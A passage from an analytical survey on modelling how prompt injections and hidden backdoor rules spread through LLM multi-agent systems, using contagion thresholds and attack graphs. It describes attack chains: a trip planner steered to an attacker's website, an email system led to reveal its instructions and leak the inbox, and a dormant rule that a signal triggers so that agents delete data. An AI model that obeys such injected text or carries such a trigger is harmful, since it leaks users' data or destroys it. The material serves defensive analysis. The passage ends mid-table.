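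Some agent systems work by a kind of vote. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) describes systems in which several model instances propose answers, criticise one another and combine the results. An agent that accepts a claim only when at least 40% of its sources support it would resist one corrupted source out of three, but not one out of two. Extra sources help only if the attacker cannot corrupt them together, for example by publishing a page that all of them copy. Mixing agents with high and low thresholds may not help either, since Watts found that networks with more varied thresholds were less stable.

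In the two-agent example, A takes instructions from one web page and B from one memory store. Each agent has only one neighbour, so if that neighbour is corrupted, the corrupted share is 100% and meets any threshold. Watts's rule then gives the same result as the attack graph. An injected instruction generally does not need a majority of neighbours to be corrupted, and contagion is the better model for that case.

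### Contagion

In a contagion model, a corrupted component passes a copy of the corruption to its neighbours. The standard model for infections that leave no immunity is SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible). In each step, a corrupted component corrupts each neighbour with probability β and returns to normal with probability δ. A recovered component can catch the corruption again immediately.

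Agents copy errors from one another, which is the main requirement for a contagion model. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent typically accepts a flawed input from another agent as a valid premise, where a human colleague might question it. *CASPIAN* (2026), which presents a system for detecting cascades, lists messages, memory and tools as channels through which agents pass on corrupted results. An agent recovers when its session ends and its context disappears, or when someone deletes a bad memory entry. Experiments are needed to determine whether constant values of β and δ describe real agents.

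The condition for an infection to grow dates from a 2003 conference paper by Yang Wang and others. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), give a fuller derivation. Let pᵢ(t) be the probability that component i is corrupted at step t, and let Wⱼᵢ be 1 if component j can pass data to i, and 0 otherwise. Then

pᵢ(t) ≤ (1 − δ) × pᵢ(t − 1) + β × Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ pⱼ(t − 1).

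The first term is the chance that i was already corrupted and has not recovered. The second adds up the chances that each neighbour corrupts i. The right-hand side can exceed the left because it counts some cases twice, such as when two neighbours corrupt i in the same step. This is rare while few components are corrupted, so the two sides are nearly equal early on.

Writing all the probabilities as one vector p turns this into p(t) ≤ Q p(t − 1), where Q = (1 − δ)I + βWᵀ. Here I is the identity matrix and Wᵀ is the adjacency matrix W with its rows and columns swapped. After many steps, repeated multiplication by Q shrinks or enlarges the vector at a rate set by Q's largest eigenvalue, which is 1 − δ + βλ₁. The number λ₁ is the spectral radius of W, its largest absolute eigenvalue. The infection grows if 1 − δ + βλ₁ is greater than 1, or more simply if

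β × λ₁ > δ.

If β × λ₁ is less than δ, the infection dies out exponentially.

The spectral radius is a kind of average number of neighbours that gives extra weight to well-connected nodes. If every node has d two-way links, it is d. For a hub with d neighbours that have no other links, it is √d. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested the condition on a map of 11,461 internet networks with fewer than six links each on average. A few large hubs raise the spectral radius to about 75, so an infection can persist even if β is about a seventy-fifth of δ. Simulated infections died out below the predicted threshold and survived above it on this map and five other graphs. These results support the mathematics, but the simulations used the model's own rule of spread and no data from real outbreaks.

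The derivation assumes that every link has the same β, that every node has the same δ and that all links run both ways. It also treats the states of neighbouring nodes as independent, although an infected node's neighbours are more likely than others to be infected. Even without the independence assumption, infections are guaranteed to die out below the threshold. *Epidemic Thresholds with External Agents* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and Shakkottai, 2013) cites a proof by Ganesh and colleagues that the expected time to extinction below the threshold is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes.

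An outbreak above the threshold isn't guaranteed to last or to grow large. Any finite network in this model eventually becomes clean by chance, although that may take longer than the age of the universe. If components become immune after recovering, an outbreak can stay small even above the threshold. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows this for nodes arranged in a ring, where the spectral radius is 2 but the expected size of an outbreak doesn't grow with the size of the ring.

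### Cycles and the two-agent example

In version 1 of the example, data flows only from F to A to S to B, so the graph has no cycles. *Acyclic Digraphs and Eigenvalues of (0,1)–Matrices* (McKay, Oggier and colleagues, 2003) cites a theorem that a directed graph has no cycles exactly when all the eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix are 0. The spectral radius of version 1 is therefore 0. Since β × 0 cannot exceed any positive δ, the condition predicts no sustained growth, however infectious the text is.

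But the attacker may need the corruption to pass through the system only once. If β is 1, the text corrupts A in the first step, S in the second and B in the third. B can then make the rogue deployment, and its later recovery will not undo that. Similarly, if a coordinator sends a corrupted plan to 50 workers and hears nothing back, the network's spectral radius is 0, but all 50 workers may still act on the plan. If the workers do report back and the coordinator reads their reports, the spectral radius becomes √50, or about 7.1, and the corruption can sustain itself when β is more than about 14% of δ.

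*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives another explanation of why cycles matter. The expected number of infections from one case is a sum over all walks that start there, with longer walks usually weighted less. Without cycles, the graph has finitely many walks, so the sum is always finite. Cycles make the number of walks infinite, and the sum is then finite only below the threshold.

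Simulations of larger directed networks show the same contrast. Drysdale and Johnson (2024), in *The Connection between Non-normality and Trophic Coherence in Directed Graphs*, infected 5% of the nodes at random and let each infected node pass the infection to all the nodes it pointed to, then recover one step later. In networks with clear layers and few loops, the infection died out. In networks with more loops, the infection persisted indefinitely in some of the nodes. They note that a process on a layered network may still reach most nodes before it dies out.

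In version 2, both agents read from and write to S. With the components in the order A, S, B, the adjacency matrix is

```
      A  S  B
A     0  1  0
S     1  0  1
B     0  1  0
```

This is a hub with two neighbours, so the spectral radius is √2, or about 1.41. Including F would not change the radius, because nothing flows back to F. The corruption is expected to grow if β is more than about 0.71 times δ.

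With only three components, there is no sudden change at that point. The table shows the average number of steps until A, S and B are all clean, calculated from the SIS rule with invented values. It assumes that δ is 0.5, that only A is corrupted at the start, and that an administrator has already disconnected F.

| β | β × √2, compared with δ = 0.5 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42, below | 3.1 steps | 4.0 steps |
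| 0.4 | 0.57, above | 3.5 steps | 6.1 steps |
| 0.6 | 0.85, above | 4.4 steps | 22.3 steps |

Doubling β from 0.3 to 0.6 adds little more than one step in version 1 but makes the corruption last more than five times as long in version 2. Reachability is therefore the important calculation for a one-way pipeline, as in an attack graph. The threshold adds useful information only when there is feedback.

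Real links will not all have the same β. If each link has its own probability, the term β × √2 in version 2 becomes

√(β(A→S) × β(S→A) + β(S→B) × β(B→S)).

Each product belongs to one loop, so blocking a loop in either direction removes its whole contribution. If B loses permission to write to S, only the loop between A and S is left, and with equal probabilities the condition for growth becomes β > δ. Protecting S breaks both loops and reduces the spectral radius to 0, while protecting A leaves the loop between S and B. Chakrabarti and colleagues recommend choosing which node to protect by how much this lowers the spectral radius, and show that the choice can differ from the node with the most links.

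The threshold also depends on the timing of contacts. The calculation assumes that both agents can read S in every step. If only one agent, chosen at random, reads S in each step, each link out of S is half as likely to pass on the corruption, and the condition again becomes β > δ. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* makes the general point that these two types of contact process have different thresholds, and that the distinction matters for agents.

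All these results hold only if every component has some chance of recovery and the original source is gone. If nobody deletes the bad notes, δ for S is 0, and B reads the attacker's text every time it reads S, even in version 1. If F stays compromised and corrupts A with probability 0.6 in each step, and A recovers with probability 0.5, then A is corrupted 75% of the time in the long run, although the spectral radius is 0. Epidemiologists have a similar model for infections caught from contaminated surfaces or air. *Effective dimensional reduction of complex systems based on tensor networks* (2024) explains that a network with such a source settles at a steady level of infection instead of staying healthy.

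Banerjee and colleagues studied an outside source that can choose which node to infect next, with full knowledge of the network. Below the usual threshold, a source of fixed strength could prolong the infection, but at most for a time polynomial in the number of nodes. In their model, the source switches off once the network is clean, whereas a poisoned web page stays online after the agents recover.

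## Field tests in computer networks and power grids

Analysts used attack graphs on computer networks and cascade models on power grids long before anyone applied either method to LLM agents. An agent system is probably harder to describe than a network of ordinary computers, because its components respond to text in ways that nobody can fully specify. The methods' accuracy on networks and grids is therefore a rough upper limit on the accuracy to expect for agents.

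### MulVAL against human attackers

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with what human attackers achieved. To their knowledge, this was the first such test of an attack graph tool. It took place in a closed network of virtual machines, 199 of which belonged to eight fictitious organisations. Many ran old, unpatched software, and scripts simulated office workers who opened every attachment and clicked every link. MulVAL took its list of vulnerabilities from the Nexpose scanner and most of its other facts from configuration files.

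Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, then had 48 hours to find secret keys hidden in the networks. They used only publicly available tools and gained full control of 40 machines.

| MulVAL's prediction for full control | Machines | Fell to the attackers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

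Machines that MulVAL rated as impossible to take over were more than three times as likely to be compromised as those it rated as possible. The 34 "impossible" machines that were compromised are much stronger evidence against the tool than the 74 "possible" machines that were not, because a single successful attack refutes a claim of impossibility and a monotonic attack graph is supposed to err by including too much. The 74 are weak evidence because the attackers may have run out of time or overlooked a workable path.

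The attackers entered all 34 through vulnerabilities the scanner had missed. When Sommestad and Sandström added these by hand, MulVAL still identified only 13 of the 40 compromised machines. Under one of its rules, an attack over the network gives only limited privileges, so full control requires a further step. But the flaws the attackers used gave full control at once. With the missing vulnerabilities added and this rule corrected, MulVAL identifies all 40 machines according to the paper's results section, or 39 according to its conclusion.

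If any level of access counts as a compromise, MulVAL with the full list of vulnerabilities also catches all 40 compromised machines, but it flags the vast majority of the surviving machines too. So many false alarms may be acceptable for proving a network safe, but the results do little to show which machines are in most danger.

One could object that the exercise tested the scanner rather than the attack graph. Sommestad and Sandström reply that researchers promote attack graphs as practical because scanners can supply the facts automatically. They also cite earlier work in which scanners found only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network.

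The threefold reversal may not recur elsewhere. One Windows flaw that the scanner missed let the attackers into 24 of the 40 machines, so the exercise provides far fewer than 199 independent trials. The causes of the misses seem more likely to recur, because other scanners also have gaps and a wrong rule affects every machine it applies to.

### Later validation

Few researchers seem to have repeated the comparison with real attackers. In *From product recommendation to cyber-attack prediction* (2018), five IT experts judged six predicted attack paths. The experts worked from the same database of machines and vulnerabilities as the software, so both could easily miss a flaw that wasn't in it. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a student thesis, used a Turing test. Judges in such a test try to tell a tool's output from a human's, so a tool could pass by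 making the same mistakes as the experts.

Work from 2026 has not closed the gap. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) scores generated graphs against the known solutions to 54 web-hacking exercises but ignores extra paths, so the scores give little indication of how many predicted paths are false. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) presents software that simulates attacks and defences on an attack graph, using data from an emulated network. The researchers did not test the simulator's predictive accuracy and note that such tests have little precedent. They did check one assumption, that false alarms are equally common on all machines and for all attack steps, and found it wrong.

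Any such comparison also depends on the attacker. Holm and Helgeson, in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, ran four automated attack programs in a test network for a total of 1,700 hours. Lore compromised 97% of the machines on average, while Caldera compromised 7% and Infection Monkey none. A graph that marked every machine as reachable would match Lore's results almost perfectly but would not match Infection Monkey's at all. Reach is better understood as a limit on what a capable attacker could do than as a forecast for a particular attacker.

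### Identity paths

Graphs of accounts and permissions need less guesswork, because an organisation's own systems record who may do what. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) analysed 8.5 days of logins in an organisation with about 198,000 machines. It sampled 1,000 machines at random from those with at least one login. An attacker starting from any of 981 of them could reach more than 1,000 others by repeatedly stealing the credentials of logged-in users.

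The researchers calculated this reach without attacking the organisation. They tried some of the takeover techniques in a controlled environment and acknowledged that firewalls might block some of the paths. At the time, they knew of no such attack inside a large enterprise. *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) notes that attackers have since taken up tools such as BloodHound. Attackers would be unlikely to keep using these tools if the mapped paths rarely worked, but this evidence is indirect and does not establish what share of the paths are usable.

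### What a map of a power grid leaves out

Power companies have detailed records of their lines and substations, so missing data is a smaller problem for grids. Researchers disagree about whether a map of the connections is enough to predict a blackout. In many simple cascade models, a failed node passes its load to its neighbours. In a real grid, the current redistributes over all parallel paths, and the next line to fail may be far away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, point to the 1996 blackout in the western US, in which hundreds of miles separated many successive outages.

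Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared three measures of damage from simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test network. They removed up to ten nodes at a time, either at random or by a rule such as "most links first". Two of the measures used only the map of the network: the average distance between nodes, and connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The third was the amount of demand cut off in a simulated cascade that approximated the grid's physics.

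All three measures agreed that targeted attacks do more damage than random failures. They disagreed about which attack is worst:

| Measure of damage | Most damaging nodes to remove |
|---|---|
| Average distance | Those on the most shortest paths |
| Connectivity loss | Those with the most links |
| Blackout size | Those carrying the most power |

Across individual simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was only 0.477, so a linear fit on connectivity loss would explain about 23% of the variation in blackout size. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than 10% still caused very large blackouts. Protecting the nodes with the most links would probably help a utility somewhat, but it could miss the nodes whose loss matters most.

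Hines and colleagues were partly responding to a 2009 paper by Wang and Rong, which used a map-based model to argue that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage. In the physical model, removing the ten nodes that carried the least power cut off 5% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 72% for the ten that carried the most. Blumsack, quoted by the University of Vermont, called the earlier conclusion "a bunch of hooey". But the two papers define load differently, so the comparison is not exact.

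Korkali and colleagues challenge a different conclusion, that linking two networks makes both more fragile, as in Buldyrev's model of power stations and computers. They paired a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid with a communication network of the same size and varied the share of nodes connected across the two. A control centre used the communication network to find overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before they failed. They then removed a random 5% of the nodes and recorded how often the system could still serve at least half of the original demand.

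The researchers tested three assumptions about how failures cross between the networks. More links made the grid more robust if communication nodes never lost power, or if their chance of failing rose with the local loss of power. More links made the grid less robust only if a failed communication node also shut down its power node, which the researchers consider unrealistic. Many communication nodes have backup batteries, and a substation that loses contact with the control centre normally keeps running. In Italy's 2003 blackout, communication failures reportedly slowed the restoration of power, which is different from spreading the blackout.

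Network scientists have accepted much of this point. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, states that coupling strengthens a grid if control failures cannot disable power stations, and weakens it if they can. A map shows that a link exists, but not whether it mostly spreads failures or helps to stop them.

The physical models are simplifications too. Researchers can't black out a country as an experiment, so both studies compare one simulation with another. In their models, failures spread through overloaded lines. But Europa Press' *Sánchez atribuye el apagón a una sobretensión* (2026) reports that Spain's prime minister attributed the blackout of 28 April 2025 to excessive voltage. A model of overloads alone could miss such a blackout, even with a perfect map of the grid. Simulation remains the main tool. For example, SMC España's *La transición hacia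 las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) describes a study that examined billions of possible triggers for blackouts in Europe.

### Ranking repairs

A model that predicts poorly can still help an administrator decide what to fix first. The best direct evidence comes from *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (2005), in which Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues tested their tool NetSPA on three real networks of 200 to 3,400 computers. Scans typically flagged hundreds of machines, and NetSPA usually narrowed these to fewer than ten that an outsider would have to pass through to reach the rest. Administrators who checked the short list by hand found servers that needed patches, mistaken firewall rules and false alarms from the scanner. The short list saved them a great deal of work, but the report describes no attack on the repaired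 networks, and the list might have omitted machines whose flaws the scanner had missed.

In a larger test, Dunagan and colleagues accepted 1,745 of Heat-ray's 9,000 suggested changes over ten rounds. The number of sampled machines from which an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 41. The best of the simpler rules they tried, which looked only at how many connections each account or group had, left more than 240 such machines. Analysing the whole graph worked better than looking at each part separately, although the researchers measured success on the same kind of graph that Heat-ray used to choose the changes.

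Different methods of studying cascades give more consistent results when comparing whole network layouts than when choosing which nodes to protect. Korkali and colleagues tested five layouts in Watts's threshold model and in their physical grid model, and the order from most to least fragile was nearly the same in both. But the measures that Hines and colleagues compared gave different results for which nodes to protect within a grid.

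A ranking is reliable only if errors affect all the options about equally. In the MulVAL exercise they did not, and the ranking was reversed. Missing facts are also a bigger problem for choosing repairs than for raising an alarm. Suppose four routes lead to a database, each through a different flaw, and a scanner has an independent 50% chance of finding each flaw. The graph will show at least one route 94% of the time, so the administrator will nearly always learn that the database is exposed. But it will show all four only 6% of the time, so 94% of the time an attacker can still get in after the administrator has patched every flaw on the graph.

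In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), an automated attack tool found two parallel routes of this kind to full administrator control of a test network. Removing a permission or connection that all the routes share is safer than patching flaws one by one, because it also blocks routes that nobody has found.

### Three sources of error

Incomplete facts caused part of MulVAL's failure and would affect agent systems in the same way. In the two-agent example, if the inventory omitted A's permission to write to S, the graph would have no route from F to B, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that B was safe. Such permissions are at least easier to list than the web pages and documents an agent might read.

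A wrong rule can do more damage than a missing fact because the software applies it everywhere. MulVAL's rule about privileges caused it to miss 27 compromised machines even after the researchers supplied the missing vulnerabilities. The rules analysts add for agents have been tested much less than MulVAL's. Assuming that an agent always obeys the text it reads avoids such misses, but it may mark almost every component as reachable. The more cautious reading of MulVAL's output had a similar problem, flagging most of the surviving machines.

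An analyst with a complete map can still misjudge the risk by assuming the wrong spreading mechanism. Suppose a third agent, C, checks A's notes before B reads them. A map of data flows shows C as one more component that an attacker could corrupt, but doesn't show what C does with the notes. If C deletes 80% of the malicious ones, the chance of a rogue deployment in the earlier example falls from 15% to 3%. If C instead summarises every note and sends the summary to ten other agents that can deploy software, it gives the attacker ten new routes.

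## Formal attack-graph models of agent systems

Since 2025, several research groups have adapted attack graphs to LLM agents. Each had to decide what counts as a node, a link, a precondition and a harm. Agents had no counterpart to the public list of software flaws that MulVAL relies on, and there were no agreed rules for how the compromise of one component leads to the compromise of another.

### ATAG's facts for agents

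The most direct translation comes from Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*. They kept MulVAL's reasoning engine and wrote new facts and rules for it, which *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* describes as substantial engineering work in any new domain. An analyst describes an application with these facts:

| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| inputAgent, outputAgent | Which agent takes the user's request, and which delivers the final text or action |
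| execCode | Which tools an agent has |
| hacl | One agent passes data directly to another, through its output, short-term memory or long-term memory |
| dataFlow | Two agents exchange data indirectly, through shared storage |
| externalInteraction | An agent exchanges data with an outside service, such as a website or mail server |
| llmEngine | Which language model an agent runs on |
| vulExists | A recorded attack works on that model |
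| missingGuardrail | An agent lacks a certain defence, such as a filter on its input |

A monotonic analysis cannot handle a step that depends on something being absent, such as a filter. ATAG avoids this problem by recording the absence as a fact of its own, missingGuardrail. However, this treats a filter as perfect. If the analyst deletes the missingGuardrail fact, every step that relied on it disappears, although real filters stop only some injections.

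ATAG's facts contain more detail than the rules for its two case studies use. Those rules accept any channel between agents, so a note that stays in long-term memory for a month has the same effect as a message that the next agent reads at once. None of the rules uses execCode. To trace the effects of one poisoned tool, an analyst has to write a new rule first.

Gandhi and colleagues built a database to supply the vulExists facts. Each record lists an attack, the model version it worked on, the technique, the tools involved, the severity and, where available, the published success rate. For example, one record describes a planted document that makes Llama 3 8B disclose private data, with a success rate of 64%. At publication, the database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks.

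Coverage is thin, with 44 records spread over 37 model versions, so at least 30 versions have only one record each. ATAG's trip-planner attack needs three different records. If the same application ran entirely on one of those 30 versions, the graph would show no attack path, and the application would look safe because nobody had entered the other attacks. MulVAL had the same weakness when its scanner missed flaws.

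### From an injection to a misleading itinerary

The trip planner has three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The city-selection agent extracts the destination, dates and interests from the user's request. The research agent looks up hotels, restaurants and sights on the web. The itinerary agent turns the results into a day-by-day plan.

The attacker adds an instruction to the user's request that steers the research towards a particular website. The city-selection agent passes the instruction on, and the research agent visits the site, where hidden text recommends a stop chosen by the attacker. The itinerary agent includes the stop, and the traveller may end up somewhere dangerous.

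ATAG derives this in three steps. A simplified version of the rule for the middle step is:

```
excessive_agency(Agent) if
    prompt_injection(Previous)
    and passes_data(Previous, Agent)
    and runs_on(Agent, Model)
    and known_attack(Model, external_interaction)
    and contacts(Agent, internet)
```

1. The city-selection agent is open to prompt injection. It takes the user's input, it has no input filter, and the database lists a suitable attack on its model.
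2. The research agent is open to "excessive agency", meaning that it can be led to act beyond its task. It receives data from the city-selection agent and contacts the internet, and the database lists a second attack.
3. The itinerary agent is open to misinformation. It receives data from the research agent and writes the final output, and the database lists a third attack.

The resulting graph has 18 nodes: twelve facts, three rule applications, two intermediate results and the final harm. It is a single chain in which every fact is necessary, so each of the twelve is a minimal cut set by itself. Some cuts, such as disconnecting the itinerary agent, would disable the application. The graph also gives the same value to cuts that differ greatly in strength, such as restricting the research agent to approved websites, which ordinary software can enforce, and adding an input filter to the city-selection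 agent, which would work some of the time.

The rules also overstate how well the input filter protects the system. They only allow an injection to start at the agent that takes the user's request, so the graph contains no attack once a filter is placed there. But the research agent still browses the web and could find the attacker's page through an ordinary search. The rules therefore miss the "man-in-the-environment" attacker. An analyst could add the missing rule in a few lines, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

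### Expressing an attack and predicting one

ATAG's other case study is an email responder with five agents. An orchestrator hands work to agents that fetch, categorise and prioritise messages and draft replies. The attacker first sends an email that gets the system to reveal its instructions, then uses them to write a second email that extracts private messages from the inbox.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG "successfully captured all demonstrated vulnerabilities and attack paths", but they designed the attacks themselves and wrote the rules to describe them. The result shows that an analyst can express these attacks in MulVAL's logic. It doesn't show whether ATAG would find an attack its developers had not thought of, or whether other paths it draws would work. To test prediction, researchers would need to fix the rules in advance, apply them to unfamiliar applications and let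 independent attackers try to compromise them, as Sommestad and Sandström did for MulVAL.

The email rules closely follow one scenario. The rule for leaking private messages requires that the drafting agent can also be made to leak its instructions. In the demonstration, the attacker obtained the instructions first, but an attacker who guessed how the system worked could skip the email that extracts them. An administrator who relied on the graph might prevent the leak of instructions and wrongly conclude that the inbox was safe. Over-approximation normally protects an analyst from this kind of error, but an unnecessary precondition removes that protection.

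### Multiplying published success rates

ATAG also uses the published success rates to rank agents and paths by risk. An agent's score is the success rate of an attack on its model multiplied by its number of connections to other agents. Suppose the rate is 60% for every agent in the trip planner. The research agent has two connections and scores 1.2, while the itinerary agent has one and scores 0.6, even though it writes the plan that the traveller follows. These scores are not probabilities, and the number of connections is a rough measure of the harm an attack could cause.

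ATAG gives paths a separate score. For each rule, it multiplies the scores of all the facts and earlier results that feed into the rule, then multiplies by the rule's own score. If several rules lead to the same result, it takes the highest score. The score at the end of a path is the path's overall risk.

This method mishandles shared causes, as the simple formulas for ordinary attack graphs do. In the email responder, the final leak depends on the orchestrator's injection both directly and through several intermediate results. Tracing the rules back from the leak shows that the injection's success rate enters the product four times. If that rate were 80%, this single event would multiply the score by 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, whereas a Bayesian attack graph would count the event once.

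Even if the arithmetic were correct, it would be unclear what the rates measure. Most of the published attacks target a model on its own. Gandhi and colleagues cite evidence that agents with web access are more vulnerable, so they added their own attacks on such agents. Attack papers also tend to report the versions that worked well, after researchers had tuned them to a particular model and task.

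Each agent in a chain also reads what the previous one wrote, which may weaken the attack or make it look more trustworthy. Suppose each of the trip planner's agents follows the attacker in 80% of separate tests. Multiplying these rates gives 51% for the whole chain, but as with agents A and B, the agents may fail in the same tests. Even if the rates stayed the same in the chain, the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and only tests of the whole chain can determine it.

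### Labels in place of attack rules

Writing rules for every attack is slow. Invariant Labs (2025) proposed toxic flow analysis, which gives each tool a few labels. The software builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools, then finds and scores those that match a known dangerous pattern. It can also use records of the agent's past actions.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two patterns. A data leak needs a tool that brings in untrusted content, a tool that exposes private data and a tool that can send information out. A destructive flow needs a tool that brings in untrusted content and one that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. One tool can have several of these labels. A mail tool that reads an inbox and sends messages has all three for a data leak, so it can complete that pattern alone.

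The method needs no database of attacks, because the labels describe what a tool can do whichever model uses it. With the labels, the analyst also doesn't have to examine every combination of tools separately. In the two-agent example, F is an untrusted source, R exposes private data and M is an exit, so the software would flag agent A for a data leak.

Labels can fail for agent B, which reads notes from S and can deploy software. This counts as a destructive flow only if S is labelled untrusted. Someone labelling tools one at a time might reasonably consider S safe, since only the company's own agent writes to it. A logical attack graph would derive the danger from the facts that A reads F and writes to S. A labelling tool would have to pass the untrusted label from F through A to S to find it.

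False alarms are also a concern, because an assistant that can search the web, read files and send mail matches the data-leak pattern however well its model resists injections, and many useful assistants have all three abilities. The announcement gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms. It accompanied the release of a scanner, and according to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), Snyk, a company that sells security software, had bought Invariant Labs the month before. The claim that this was "the first principled approach" to the problem therefore deserves some scepticism.

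### What makes one tool lead to another

Other models try to say more precisely when one tool leads to another. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, draw a link in two cases: when a field in one tool's output has the right data type for a required input of another, or when a piece of text from one tool's output, such as an access token, repeatedly turns up in another's input during test runs. They then calculate a blast radius, an idea they take from attack graphs:

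blast radius = high-risk tools reachable from the entry tool ÷ all high-risk tools.

High-risk tools are those that can leak data or do something irreversible. The defender chooses which tools to permit, and the attacker then chooses the entry tool with the largest blast radius. In tests on three benchmarks, the blast radius was 100% when the agent could use every tool and 15.9% after the researchers' method removed permissions the tasks did not need.

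Links based on data types can include false connections and miss real ones. A text field matches any text input, so many links will never carry an attack. Real connections can be missed because the model writes the inputs itself. For example, a web page could lead an agent to call a payment tool that requires a number even if the fetch tool returns only text. Luo and colleagues assume that an injection can redirect the agent to tools its task does not need. On that assumption, an attacker might reach every high-risk tool still permitted, and the true blast radius could be larger than the calculated one.

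In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) link tools by meaning instead. They use a language model to list each tool's preconditions, effects and possible harms, and then to judge whether one tool's effect could satisfy another's precondition. For example, a tool that creates a document provides the document that a sharing tool needs. They start from tools that could cause harm, follow the links backwards at random, and use a model to turn each path into a realistic task in a simulated environment with 914 tools.

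Jung and colleagues built 250 such scenarios for each of four models. Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm in 7.6% of its scenarios and GLM-5.2 in 31.6%, with GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in between. The scenarios could involve causes other than an attacker, and each model received its own set, so these are not success rates for one fixed attack. Most of the paths did not end in harm, and Jung and colleagues accordingly treat a link as something that supports the next step without guaranteeing it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) maps how agents with separate permissions can influence each other. A positive result in its analysis likewise marks a configuration for review but does not establish that an attack would run from start to finish.

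A graph that only links pairs of tools also cannot represent harms that need two things at once, such as the file leak in the two-agent example, where an agent needs both R and M. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this in general, showing that two sets of capabilities can each be safe but become unsafe when combined, and that pairwise links cannot capture this. Checking every component separately therefore cannot establish that a system is safe.

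Spera's remedy is a link that starts from several nodes and applies only when all of them are present. As Spera acknowledges, this is equivalent to the kind of logical rule MulVAL uses, so logical attack graphs could always represent such harms. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results together. These were ordinary tasks, not attacks, and Spera holds a provisional patent on the method, but the figure suggests that a purely pairwise graph would misrepresent many agents.

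### A dormant rule with several routes

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, applies the same logic to a whole population of agents. In the scenario, many agents share an artifact, such as a plugin, a model or a memory record, that contains a hidden rule. The rule does nothing until a certain signal arrives, perhaps in a routine email, and then leads each agent to delete everything it can reach. Large-scale damage requires six conditions:

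- I: the hidden rule is present.
- D: it survives until someone uses it.
- T: a signal activates it.
- A: the agent can get a harmful action carried out.
- W: something valuable is within reach of that action.
- U: detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage.

The rule and its signal must also reach enough agents, and Matsuoka describes three routes. A compromised release can carry the rule (R_I), with a later broadcast carrying the signal (R_T). Alternatively, an attacker can plant the rule in clean agents' memory or settings after release (R_S) and then broadcast the signal. Or infected agents can pass the attack to one another (R_P). The full condition for the harm is

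I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U ∧ [(R_I ∧ R_T) ∨ (R_S ∧ R_T) ∨ R_P],

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

The minimal cut sets follow from this formula. Removing any one of the six shared conditions blocks every route. A defender who cannot do that can either block both the broadcast and the spread between agents, {R_T, R_P}, or block compromised releases, later planting and the spread between agents, {R_I, R_S, R_P}. Scanning new releases covers only R_I, so it leaves two routes open.

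Some of these cuts are much easier to enforce than others. Removing I, D or T requires showing that no model or memory store contains a hidden rule, or that no text will activate it. Software outside the model can remove A by refusing certain actions, or W by making data read-only. Protected offline backups remove U, although they do not prevent the first deletions. The cut {R_T, R_P} blocks messages, but it would not stop a date from acting as the signal. Matsuoka lists dates among the possible triggers, and an agent can check the date without receiving a broadcast.

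Matsuoka found no public incident up to 5 August 2026 that had traversed the whole graph, although experiments and incidents had demonstrated separate parts of it. The paper grades the evidence for each link but does not combine the grades, because a link that works in one experiment may work less well, or not at all, after the others. For the same reason, Matsuoka says the conditions "are not probability products", which is a direct objection to scores like ATAG's. The lack of a complete incident is only weak evidence that the attack would fail, since the attack needs many conditions at once and organisations do not disclose everything. Still, nobody has observed the full chain that the cut sets are meant to break.

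The route between agents connects this attack graph to a contagion model. Matsuoka considers two groups, networked agents and more isolated ones, with invented rates of spread. One infected networked agent infects 0.75 others of its kind and 0.40 isolated agents on average. One infected isolated agent infects 0.45 of its kind and 0.55 networked agents. Each group alone would recover, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. Together they have a spectral radius of 1.092, so the infection is expected to grow at first. If a and d are the rates within the groups, both below 1, and b and c are the rates between them, growth requires

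b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d).

Here 0.40 × 0.55 is 0.22, and 0.25 × 0.55 is about 0.14. An administrator who tested the groups separately would miss the danger, just as one who checked R and M separately would miss the leak.

### From flaws to tendencies

The models differ in what they put on the graph:

| Model | Node | Link | Precondition | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Fact or rule about an agent | Rule applies | Connection, known attack, missing defence | Misinformation or data leak |
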